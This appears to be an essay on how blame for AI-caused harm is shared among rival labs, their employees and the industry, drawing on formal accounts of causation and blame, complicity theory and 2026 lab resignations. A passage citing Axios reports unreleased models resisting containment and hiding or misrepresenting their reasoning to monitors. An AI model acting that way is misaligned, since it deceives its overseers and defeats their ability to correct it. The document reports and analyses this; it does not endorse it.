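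The same thing could happen with AI. Thieves might steal one lab's model and use it to prepare an attack on a hospital for Friday, but other criminals might use a second lab's model to shut the hospital down on Thursday. The first lab was as careless as the second, but it didn't cause the shutdown.

When no single contribution was decisive, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first write down a model that lists the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. They then check whether the outcome would depend on the act if some of the other facts were different. People can still disagree about the model, but they can see what they disagree about.

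One such disagreement is about what options people had. Suppose a factory discharges 15 units of waste into a river, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to injure someone. If the first factory could only discharge all of its waste or none, the second factory's 13 units were not a cause, because they were neither enough alone nor needed alongside the first factory's 15. But if the first factory could have discharged only 4 units, the 13 count as a cause, because they would then have been needed to reach 14. AI companies can usually limit how widely they release a model, so a small lab can't easily escape blame by pointing out that a bigger rival had enough users to cause the harm alone.

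### Degrees of responsibility

Under the NESS test, a lab is either a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern also measure how close an agent came to being decisive. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent decisive. An agent who is not a cause scores zero. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

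If all five labs deploy in the hospital example, two would have to hold back before any of the others became decisive. Each lab therefore scores 1/3. The table gives the scores for this case and some variations.

| Deployments needed for harm | Labs that deploy | k | Score of each lab that deploys | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 1⅔ |
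| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |

The scores need not add up to one, unlike Shapley shares, which divide a fixed total. When exactly three labs deploy, each could have prevented the entire harm by holding back, so each scores 1. On this measure, the head of one of these labs would be wrong to say that it bears only a third of the responsibility because three companies were involved.

But the measure still allows some dilution. When two more labs deploy, the score of each of the first three falls from 1 to 1/3, although their conduct hasn't changed. It would be strange if a lab became less blameworthy because others behaved just as badly. Parfit's two gunmen would each score 1/2, but hardly anyone would think each deserved half the blame of a lone murderer.

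Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their definition deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter to moral blame. A low score is still useful to regulators because it shows that the harm had many redundant causes. A score of 1/3, for example, means that at least three labs have to change course together to prevent the harm, so a regulator who persuades only one of them will not prevent it.

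Halpern also discusses other formulas. One makes the score fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, which would give each of the five labs 1/4. Another depends on how many different changes would make the agent decisive. There are 15 ways to change what the other four labs did, and in 6 of them exactly two still deploy, which makes the fifth lab decisive. That lab would then score 6/15, or 0.4. If one deployment were enough for harm, only 1 of the 15 changes would make the lab decisive. Halpern reports some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly the way the original formula does, and later evidence that they also consider how many ways an agent could become decisive.

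*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which it matters how many ways each player could have helped change the outcome. Players 1 and 3 could together have changed it, and so could players 2 and 3. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three a score of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. Players 1 and 2 might be AI labs, and player 3 a chip supplier whose cooperation either lab would need to prevent a harm. It seems reasonable to hold the supplier more responsible than either lab.

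### Blame and what a lab believed

A lab usually has to decide before it knows what its rivals will do. Chockler and Halpern account for this kind of uncertainty by defining degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has a live bullet and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

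In the hospital example, suppose a lab deploys believing it equally likely that exactly three labs, including itself, will deploy or that all five will. Its degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3, or 2/3. If all five do deploy, its degree of responsibility is only 1/3, but its degree of blame is still 2/3, because it deployed believing it had an even chance of being decisive.

The result is often much higher than the chance of being decisive. If a lab thinks that each of the other four has an independent 70% chance of deploying, there is a 26% chance that exactly two of them will, which would make its own deployment decisive. Its degree of blame is about 0.55, because it also gets partial scores for the cases in which three or four of the others deploy.

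The degree of blame can change once the harm has happened. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Glenn falls ill, Joe has added only 10 percentage points of risk. After Glenn falls ill, there is a one-in-three chance that the spray was responsible, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3. Much of the harm from AI may be like this, because fraud and hacking already existed and it will often be impossible to tell which attacks would have happened without the new models.

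A drawback of basing blame on beliefs is that it rewards cynicism. A lab that is sure all its rivals will deploy has a degree of blame of 1/3, half that of the lab that thought it might well be decisive. If all the labs are equally cynical, each has a degree of blame of 1/3.

### Labs that could have coordinated

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, adds the cost of acting differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death. The formula is:

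blameworthiness = δ × (N − c) ÷ N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent believed the act would make the harm, compared with the alternative. The extra cost of the alternative is c, and a larger N gives that cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives. Suppose a lab believed that deploying would raise the chance of harm from 60% to 80%, and that holding back would cost it 25, with N set at 100. Its blameworthiness is 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15.

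This formula makes the problem of cynicism worse. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows this with the example of a hundred fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die. Because no fisherman believed he could make a difference, each one's δ is close to zero, and so is his blameworthiness. Their beliefs are hard to call unreasonable, since they turned out to be right. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

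Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first work out how much blame the group deserves. They use the same formula, but compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and include the cost of coordination. If the fishermen have no common language, coordination is nearly impossible and the blame is close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on limits, the blame is high. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members by Shapley value.

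Suppose five labs could have made an agreement that would have cut the chance of harm from 90% to 10%, at a cost of 25 on a scale of 100. The group's blameworthiness is the reduction in the chance of harm, 0.8, multiplied by 0.75 to account for the cost, which gives 0.6. If the labs are interchangeable, each lab's share is 0.12, even if each was certain that it could not change the outcome alone.

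This calculation depends on whether the group could have coordinated, not whether its members wanted to. The fishermen might have disliked the expense of lobbying politicians for a limit on catches, but they could still have done it. Similarly, labs can't use their lack of interest in an agreement as an excuse, although they can point to what the agreement would have cost them. In practice, those costs are very hard to estimate. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that a full model of how a group might come to coordinate could be impossible to build.

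The final step, dividing 0.6 by five, is the least convincing for blame because it again treats blame as a fixed amount. Each lab's share would be smaller if there were ten labs and nothing else changed. That may be a sensible way to share a bill. But if five chief executives could have prevented a disaster by meeting for a day and none of them tried, each is not obviously less to blame than a single executive who could have prevented it with one phone call and didn't.

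### When nobody is responsible

Whether overdetermination leaves a responsibility void depends on what it takes for one person to be responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

- The person is capable of acting intentionally and of telling right from wrong.
- What the person did was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
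- The person had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to be a cause.

There is a void if nobody meets all three conditions. The last requires that an agent could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even if they could not have prevented it. In the hospital example, each of the five labs was a cause and could have avoided being one by holding back. If holding back was a reasonable option, all five are responsible, although none was decisive. Braham and van Hees give the example of a bank teller who is not responsible for a robbery because they could have stopped it only by seriously risking their life. To be excused in the same way, a lab would have to argue that falling behind its rivals is comparable, which seems implausible if it only means lower revenue.

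Responsibility voids can still arise, as when two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. If they guess differently and miss each other, neither is responsible, because neither had a strategy with a better chance of success. A void can also come from false but justified beliefs. Suppose each of the five labs had excellent evidence that all the others had strong safeguards, and so was certain that its own weak model could not help bring the total to three. If all of them were wrong, they jointly caused the harm but none is responsible for it. The labs must be certain for this to hold, because a lab that saw even a small chance that two others were careless could have reduced its chance of contributing by improving its own safeguards.

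The philosopher Philip Pettit described a third way a responsibility void could arise, and it could happen inside a lab. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether a model passes three safety criteria. Each member thinks it fails a different criterion, so every criterion gets two votes out of three, and the committee releases the model although all three members think it unsafe. Pettit argues that in such cases no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees answer that each member could have voted against the model on every criterion. There is a void only if voting insincerely would have been wrong, which is hard to believe when lives are at stake.

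Braham and van Hees concluded in 2011 that the conditions for responsibility voids are "so restrictive" that voids matter less than people had supposed. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, agree about Pettit's committee but prove that voids can arise under other voting procedures, even if members may vote insincerely. Procedures avoid voids if, roughly, meeting a given criterion always counts in the same direction. A release rule like the one just described meets this condition.

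Braham and van Hees later wrote that their reasons for thinking voids rare are not very convincing outside committees. They don't estimate how often serious failures of coordination occur. Rival labs are not a committee, and they keep some of their safeguards secret, so they could make justified mistakes about one another. But unlike the two friends, they can talk to each other before they choose.

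The drawback of a procedure that rules out voids is that it must sometimes make different people responsible for different features of the result. Braham and van Hees prove that this holds unless one agent can dictate the outcome. They illustrate it with the 2000 American presidential election. Ralph Nader's voters in Florida could have reduced their chance of contributing to George W. Bush's victory by voting for Al Gore, so they are responsible for a victory that most of them did not want. People who start a lab because they fear reckless AI development could become responsible for such development in much the same way.

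Other formal results are less encouraging. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that if everyone has perfect information, the only procedures in which some individual is always responsible are "elected dictatorships", where the group in effect picks one member to decide. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, reach a similar result for procedures that prevent several people from sharing responsibility. The AI industry has no such single decision-maker. A regulator with the final say over every release would come close, and people would then know whom to hold responsible for a bad release.

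Even when some individuals are responsible for a harm, their responsibility may seem too small for it, as in Britain's infected blood scandal. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as another possible case. After an AI disaster that killed thousands of people, such a shortfall seems more likely than a void, where no one is responsible.

### What the labs knew

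Ignorance is the other main excuse. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug that kills people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, the degree of blame is zero based on the doctor's actual beliefs. But if the side effect is well documented, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high based on what the doctor should have believed. The formula is the same in both cases, and the dispute is over which beliefs to put into it. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, notes that philosophers often use negligence to test theories of responsibility, because a good theory has to explain when ignorance is an excuse and when it is itself a fault.

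The leading labs can't claim the dangers were unforeseen, because their own staff describe them in public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) quotes a September post by Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote that development is quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly promoted a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

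More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside the two companies. According to them, both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

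OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, and it concerns what employees believe, which may differ from what executives believe. It also does not show that either company has wrongly released anything, since a careful lab would also withhold a model it found unsafe. But if one of these models later causes the kind of harm that employees have warned about, the company's leaders will find it very hard to say that they could not have known. Withholding a model also leaves some risk. Anthropic told Mills that doing so "doesn't make it safe", and Mills writes that unreleased models have already caused serious security incidents.

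A lab might reply that it knew only that harm was possible. In Chockler and Halpern's framework, uncertainty can raise or lower blame, depending on what the lab would otherwise have known. Suppose that all five labs deploy, and that one of them expected this but thought the number of deployments needed to cause harm was equally likely to be anything from one to five. Its degree of blame is the average of 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, or about 0.46. It would have been 0.2 if the lab had known that one deployment was enough, and 1 if it had known that all five were needed.

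If the lab also thought there was a 90% chance that no number of deployments would do any harm, its degree of blame would fall to about 0.05. The formula does not include how bad the harm is, so it assigns very little blame for taking a small chance of disaster. Taking a 10% risk of crashing a website may not be wrong, but taking a 10% risk of killing thousands of people requires an extremely good reason. Knowingly taking a serious risk without such a reason is reckless, which most people and most legal systems consider worse than failing to notice the risk. So a lab that has said publicly that it may be unable to control its models is in a worse position than one that reasonably thought they were safe.

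This seems to punish honesty, since a lab that studies the dangers and publishes what it finds gives its critics better evidence than one that keeps quiet. We should therefore judge the quiet lab by what it ought to have known. It can read its rivals' warnings, and if it skipped an affordable test, we can ask what the test would have shown. Publishing a warning also helps other labs and governments to act, which should count in a lab's favour. Ignorance then excuses a lab only for harms that reasonable testing would have missed. There may be many such harms. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. But a lab that knows its tests may fail in this way also knows that passing them is weaker evidence of safety.

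Some people inside the labs may know the risks and sincerely believe that they are right to continue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute about whether people must be aware that their conduct is wrong, all things considered, to be blameworthy for it. If they must, an executive who honestly but mistakenly believes that the company makes the industry safer is not to blame for continuing. Others think it is enough to be aware of the facts that make the conduct wrong, or even just capable of that awareness, and on that view sincerity is no defence. The second view seems more plausible here, because an executive who knows that a product might kill people, and who will become rich if the argument for building it is sound, has a strong reason to have somebody else check that argument.

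## Whether companies, the industry or employees bear the responsibility

People who blame a lab for a disaster may mean the company itself or only some of the people who work there. The difference matters most when every individual's fault is small compared with the harm, as it may have been in Britain's infected blood scandal. If a company can be to blame in its own right, it can answer for the share of the harm that individual faults don't account for, but otherwise perhaps nobody can.

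### Whether a company can be to blame

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies have intentions of their own. A company has a chart of who may decide what, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. French imagined executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. One votes in favour because of a bribe. The bribe explains that executive's vote, but Gulf itself joins the cartel, and its reason has to do with the company's policies and profits.

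A sceptic can reply that "Gulf's reason" is only shorthand for what some executives wrote down. Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a stronger argument in *Group Agency* (2011), which starts from a problem with voting. Suppose a lab's three directors decide everything by majority vote. In January they vote on whether a rival is about to release a powerful model, and in March on whether it would be acceptable to release their own model if the rival did so. In June they must decide whether releasing it is acceptable.

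| | A rival will release | If so, our release is acceptable | Our release is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the three majority views contradict one another. If the board stands by its first two votes, it has to approve a release that two of its three directors think is wrong. Pettit's safety committee faced a similar difficulty at a single meeting, but a company faces it repeatedly, because it makes decisions over many years and other people expect those decisions to be consistent. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. When that happens, we can't find out what the group thinks just by asking its members the same question, so it makes sense to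 treat the group as an agent.

On their account, we can hold an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand its options and get evidence about them, and controls which one it takes. A frontier lab seems to meet these conditions, since it employs people to study the dangers of its models and can refuse to release a model that they think is unsafe.

Manuel Velasquez rejected corporate responsibility in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). On this individualist view, agents are morally responsible only for acts they intend and carry out with their own bodies. A company has no body, and its employees do everything we say it does. Individualists also worry that people who blame a company will stop looking for the guilty individuals, and that punishing the company hurts staff and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

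The voting example doesn't really refute Velasquez, because the directors can see how the votes came out and could reopen January's question. If they let a dangerous release go ahead for the sake of consistency, they are at fault.

When nobody looks at the whole system, it is harder to find enough individual fault to account for the harm. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Pettit used the case to argue that a company can be gravely at fault even if no individual is. An individualist could answer that the managers were seriously at fault for dismissing the captains' request.

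List and Pettit think that a company's responsibility adds to that of its members and doesn't replace it, so an executive who approved a reckless release must answer for it whether or not the company is also responsible. The company's responsibility matters more later, because the people who approved a model may have left by the time it does serious harm. The company will still exist, and it can apologise, pay compensation and change how it works. That is a good practical reason to hold companies responsible, though it doesn't prove that they are moral agents in the way that people are.

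### Whether rival labs form a responsible group

A group may not need a board to be at fault. The labs as a group have no board and no way of voting, so they are what French called an aggregate, a collection that is nothing more than its members.

Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one example, a passenger in a subway carriage attacks another while several strangers watch. They could easily restrain the attacker together, and any reasonable person would see that they should. Held thought the strangers were responsible for failing to do so. In another example, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. Several plans would save him, but the passers-by can't agree on one, and he dies. The right plan was not obvious, so Held did not blame them for failing to carry out a particular one. She thought they could be responsible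 for failing to organize themselves into a group that could choose a plan.

The labs are more like the passers-by at the collapsed building, since they disagree about how dangerous their models are and what to do about it. But they have much less excuse, because the heads of the labs know one another and have had years to act, while the passers-by were strangers with only minutes.

It is odd to say that a group has a duty before it can make decisions. Stephanie Collins avoids this problem in *Group Duties* (2019) by arguing that only groups with a shared decision procedure can have duties. In her view, individuals without such a procedure each have a duty to respond to one another with the aim of achieving the outcome, which can include setting up a group that can achieve it. But Bill Wringe thinks even an unorganised group can have an obligation, as long as individuals can act on it.

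If Collins is right, "the industry is to blame" loosely means that several labs each failed in a duty of their own. This makes the charge easier to test, because one can check whether a particular lab proposed talks, answered other labs' proposals and helped set up a body that could decide for all of them. One need not settle whether "the industry" is an agent. A lab that did these things in good faith has a defence even if the others refused.

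Some labs may be impossible to bring into an agreement. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) on leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He argues that some participants in the AI race profess views that suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did. Such a participant weakens the case against the others only to the extent that the harm would have happened without them. If one lab out of five would never cooperate, the other four could still be at fault for not cooperating with each other. To use the fifth as an excuse, they would also need evidence that it really would refuse, since a company that hopes to discourage competitors has a reason to sound more stubborn than it is.

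### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young approached the problem through forward-looking responsibility. Her main example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) and earlier essays, was the clothing industry. Shoppers look for low prices, retailers press their suppliers, and factory owners cut wages and safety to win contracts. Many of them follow the accepted rules, but the factory workers remain poor and in danger. Young called this structural injustice. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the structure shares a responsibility to change it, which they can do only by acting with others.

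This responsibility doesn't depend on having done wrong, and Young did not regard it as a kind of blame. She thought blame was still appropriate when somebody breaks the rules, for example when an owner locks the fire exits. To decide how much each person should do, she suggested considering their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how much they stand to gain from changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

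A race between labs is much like Young's example, because each company pursues an ordinary commercial aim by mostly lawful means. Her questions also give sensible answers for people at the edges of the race. Someone who pays for a chatbot has little power over the race and need not feel guilty, but could still support a campaign for regulation. The maker of a scarce chip has a lot of power and can be expected to do much more. Young thought even victims share the responsibility, because they have the greatest interest in change.

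Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that Young's view lets people off too easily. Suppose a lab has a forward-looking duty in 2026 to help slow the race, and does nothing. In 2027 it has failed in that duty, and it seems strange to say that we may not blame it and can only remind it of its duty for 2028. Young feared that blame makes people defensive and hinders cooperation. If so, that is a reason to be careful about when to express blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves any.

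Maeve McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice: those no one has the power to change, those powerful agents could change but don't, and those powerful agents keep going because they profit from them. On this view, powerful agents can deserve blame for failing to act. A race among about ten companies is much closer to the cases that powerful agents could change. Young's model therefore seems a better guide to what users and minor suppliers should do than to how we should judge the labs.

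### Complicity through a shared plan

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) offers a reason why one person should answer for what another does. Kutz argued that people who act on a "participatory intention", an intention to do their own part in something a group does together, are accountable for the harm the group does, whatever difference their own part makes. His example was the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. Kutz held each airman accountable for that destruction because each intended to do a part in the raid.

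On Kutz's account, an engineer who works on a wrongful project is accountable even if they could easily be replaced or their work is too small to matter. But Kutz thought that how people should be held accountable depends on their role and on who is holding them accountable. A victim, for example, might demand compensation from the company but only an acknowledgement from a junior employee.

Rival labs don't meet Kutz's condition. When OpenAI trains a model, Anthropic's staff don't intend to do their part in that project. The labs never even agreed to compete, as runners in a race do. They can still share plans on particular matters. If several labs jointly lobbied against a safety law, each would be complicit in the result under Kutz's principle, even if the others would have succeeded without that lab's help.

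Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a different standard in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that complicity requires knowingly contributing to somebody else's wrong. It doesn't require sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though doing so makes the complicity worse. By this standard, a lab that knowingly helped a careless rival could be complicit even if it hoped the rival would fail. Merely competing with the rival is a less clear case, because putting pressure on a rival is not the same as helping it. The lab in the earlier example, which launched early and caused its four rivals to cut their testing, is better described as provoking their carelessness than as assisting it.

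Colleagues inside one lab share a plan. A researcher who prepares training data, an engineer who keeps the computers running and a manager who sets the release date all intend to contribute to the same model. Safety researchers are a less obvious case, because they may intend to make the model less dangerous and care little whether it succeeds. But if the company can't release a model until they have tested it, their testing is part of the plan, and they know it. Under Kutz's account, they would probably be participants in the release, but they would not be complicit in a wrong if the safety work makes the release acceptable.

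### The Coxon resignation

Employees of the leading labs have recently argued about these questions in public. Coxon, the researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or call for different conditions.

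According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes a recent statement by Anthropic that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. So Coxon objected to the plan as a whole. He thought a private company should not be making this decision, and wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

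Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, endorsed the warning the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, infers that Hubinger still finds the argument about competitors a good enough reason to work at Anthropic. That inference is plausible, but Hubinger did not write this in his reply.

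Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also responded in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In the version of the thread that The Code archived, Marks's reason for working at Anthropic is the hope that safety research will make extinction less likely.

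An executive can think their company's work is terribly dangerous and still want it to continue, because they think stopping alone would be worse. The company's decision then matches the executive's own, so this may not be List and Pettit's case of a company doing what its members oppose, and the executive can't blame the voting rules. Junior staff are in a different position, since most have no vote at all.

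Whether Hubinger is wrong to stay depends on what his work does and on whether it is permissible to do good from inside a project like this one.

### Reasons for and against joining a lab

Carlsmith answers much of this in detail in his essay, and names Hubinger as someone who seems right to work at Anthropic. He puts the chance that technology of this kind destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, so the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway.

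He joined partly because he thought his background suited the job of deciding how Claude should behave. He admits this work might not address the main danger, since most of the risk may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however good those are. He also expected to learn how labs work after years of writing about them from a distance.

The most basic objection is that Anthropic may do more harm than good. Carlsmith thinks it does more good on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Today's industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. He notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If they would all be working on safety at universities or for governments, the world without Anthropic might look much better.

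Carlsmith doesn't think this question settles whether he should work there. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, so working for a harmful one does harm. A particular job can be an exception. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab adds 2 percentage points of risk, and that hiring one more ordinary engineer would raise this by 0.001 points. A safety researcher might also add 0.001 points by strengthening the lab, for instance by making its products more attractive, but remove 0.01 points by finding a flaw that is then repaired. The researcher would then lower the risk by 0.009 points on net, even though the lab as a whole remains harmful. This effect also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If an equally good candidate was next in line, hiring the researcher adds little safety, just as hiring a replaceable engineer adds little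 danger.

Even if such a job does good, it may still be wrong to take it, as Williams suggested with his example of George and the weapons laboratory. Carlsmith leaves the full argument open and relies on the intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. Many people will share this intuition about safety researchers, but it gives little support to someone in Coxon's former job, which was to make models more capable.

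Other objections apply even to good work at a good company. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, which may make them think alike and leaves fewer for governments and charities. Carlsmith accepts that he is adding to this problem. Staff may also feel unable to criticise their employer. Carlsmith agreed beforehand that he would need the company's approval only for writing about his own work there, and says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished.

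Employees' financial stake is a harder problem, because they receive shares as well as a salary and may lose money by advising against a release. A commenter on the essay argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares hardly ever came to mind in internal arguments, and that having a secure, prestigious job among friends was a much bigger source of bias. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, giving weight to what he could donate and to his own freedom and family.

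The employee may be right that friends and status matter more than shares, but a company could quite easily give the people who judge its models cash instead of shares. Carlsmith raises this possibility and notes a drawback of the voluntary version, in which only safety staff give up their shares. Their jobs would then pay much less than jobs that make models more capable, and some good researchers would choose those instead.

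### Leaving, staying and speaking out

If only expected effects matter, Coxon's departure probably did little by itself to slow Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and a company of its size can replace a researcher. Leaving can also do harm by removing the people most likely to complain. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to go.

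Suppose ten people review each model, and six votes are enough to block a release. Seven of them would vote to block a dangerous model. If one of the seven resigns in protest, the other six can still block it. If two resign and the company replaces them with more compliant people, the release goes ahead. Each of the two might have thought that the panel could block the release without them.

Kutz's account gives a clearer reason to leave. Coxon stopped taking part and, according to Stanciuc, was leaving the industry altogether rather than joining another lab's plan. But if his three years of work at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to a wrongful project, he remains accountable for that contribution after resigning. By the same reasoning, Hubinger remains a participant even though he says publicly that the project is dangerous.

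It doesn't follow that Hubinger should resign. Lepora and Goodin think people can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to do what they are doing. They discuss the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide in 1994, some of which the killers controlled. Aid agencies that fed and treated the refugees also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed longer. Each choice was defensible, but those who stayed had to keep asking whether they were still doing enough good to justify helping murderers. A safety researcher at a lab has to ask much the same question, and Carlsmith at least says in his essay what would change his mind.

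On Collins's account, speaking out achieves the most because it can help people to organise. Coxon addressed other researchers directly, and according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then issued their own warnings. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July about slowing automated AI development. An employee who would never resign alone might resign as part of a group of two hundred, and public statements let such employees find one another.

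Coxon's leaving and Hubinger's staying each made the warning more believable. Axios reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he did not stand to profit from talking up the company's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Hubinger was speaking against the apparent interests of his current employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that the posts spread so widely because senior people still inside the labs confirmed them. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, reached only about a million when he resigned in February 2026. The vagueness of his letter, which Gizmodo mocked in *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher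 Has Held the Situation*, may also help explain his smaller audience.

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he did not take up Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban. Only evidence from inside the companies could show whether the episode changed any decision.

Young's questions about power and privilege suggest that these duties fall unequally. Senior staff can delay a release or insist on another test, while a new recruit may only be able to ask awkward questions. Most lab researchers are also well placed financially to act on principle. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay estimated that Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. People with such salaries give up a lot by leaving, but few could say, as George could, that their families depend on this particular job. It is harder to blame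 someone whose visa or medical insurance depends on the employer.

### How experts and the public assign responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, supports holding the most powerful actors responsible. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They gave high responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, but gave the people affected by AI a median of only 2 or 3 out of 5 on most risks. One expert warned that assigning responsibility to people without the power to reduce a risk could make the harm worse. Young might have answered that workers have often improved their conditions by organising, but she would have agreed that they shouldn't have to bring about change alone.

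The experts also gave comparatively low ratings to companies that supply computing power and data. This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which either of two labs would need a chip supplier's cooperation to prevent a harm. But the survey covered infrastructure providers in general, and most of them are easier to replace than the maker of a scarce chip.

The survey can't settle who within the industry is responsible, because it asked about "general-purpose AI developers" as a single category. An expert who rated them 5 might have meant each company, all of them together or the people who run them. Several experts said they gave developers high ratings because preventing harm where a model is designed is more effective than dealing with it afterwards.

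Experiments with the public have measured blame more directly, although they predate the wide use of AI agents. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 Americans read about a woman whom a company's AI system had turned down for a job. Some read that the system gave no explanation, some that it cited her lack of experience, and some that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

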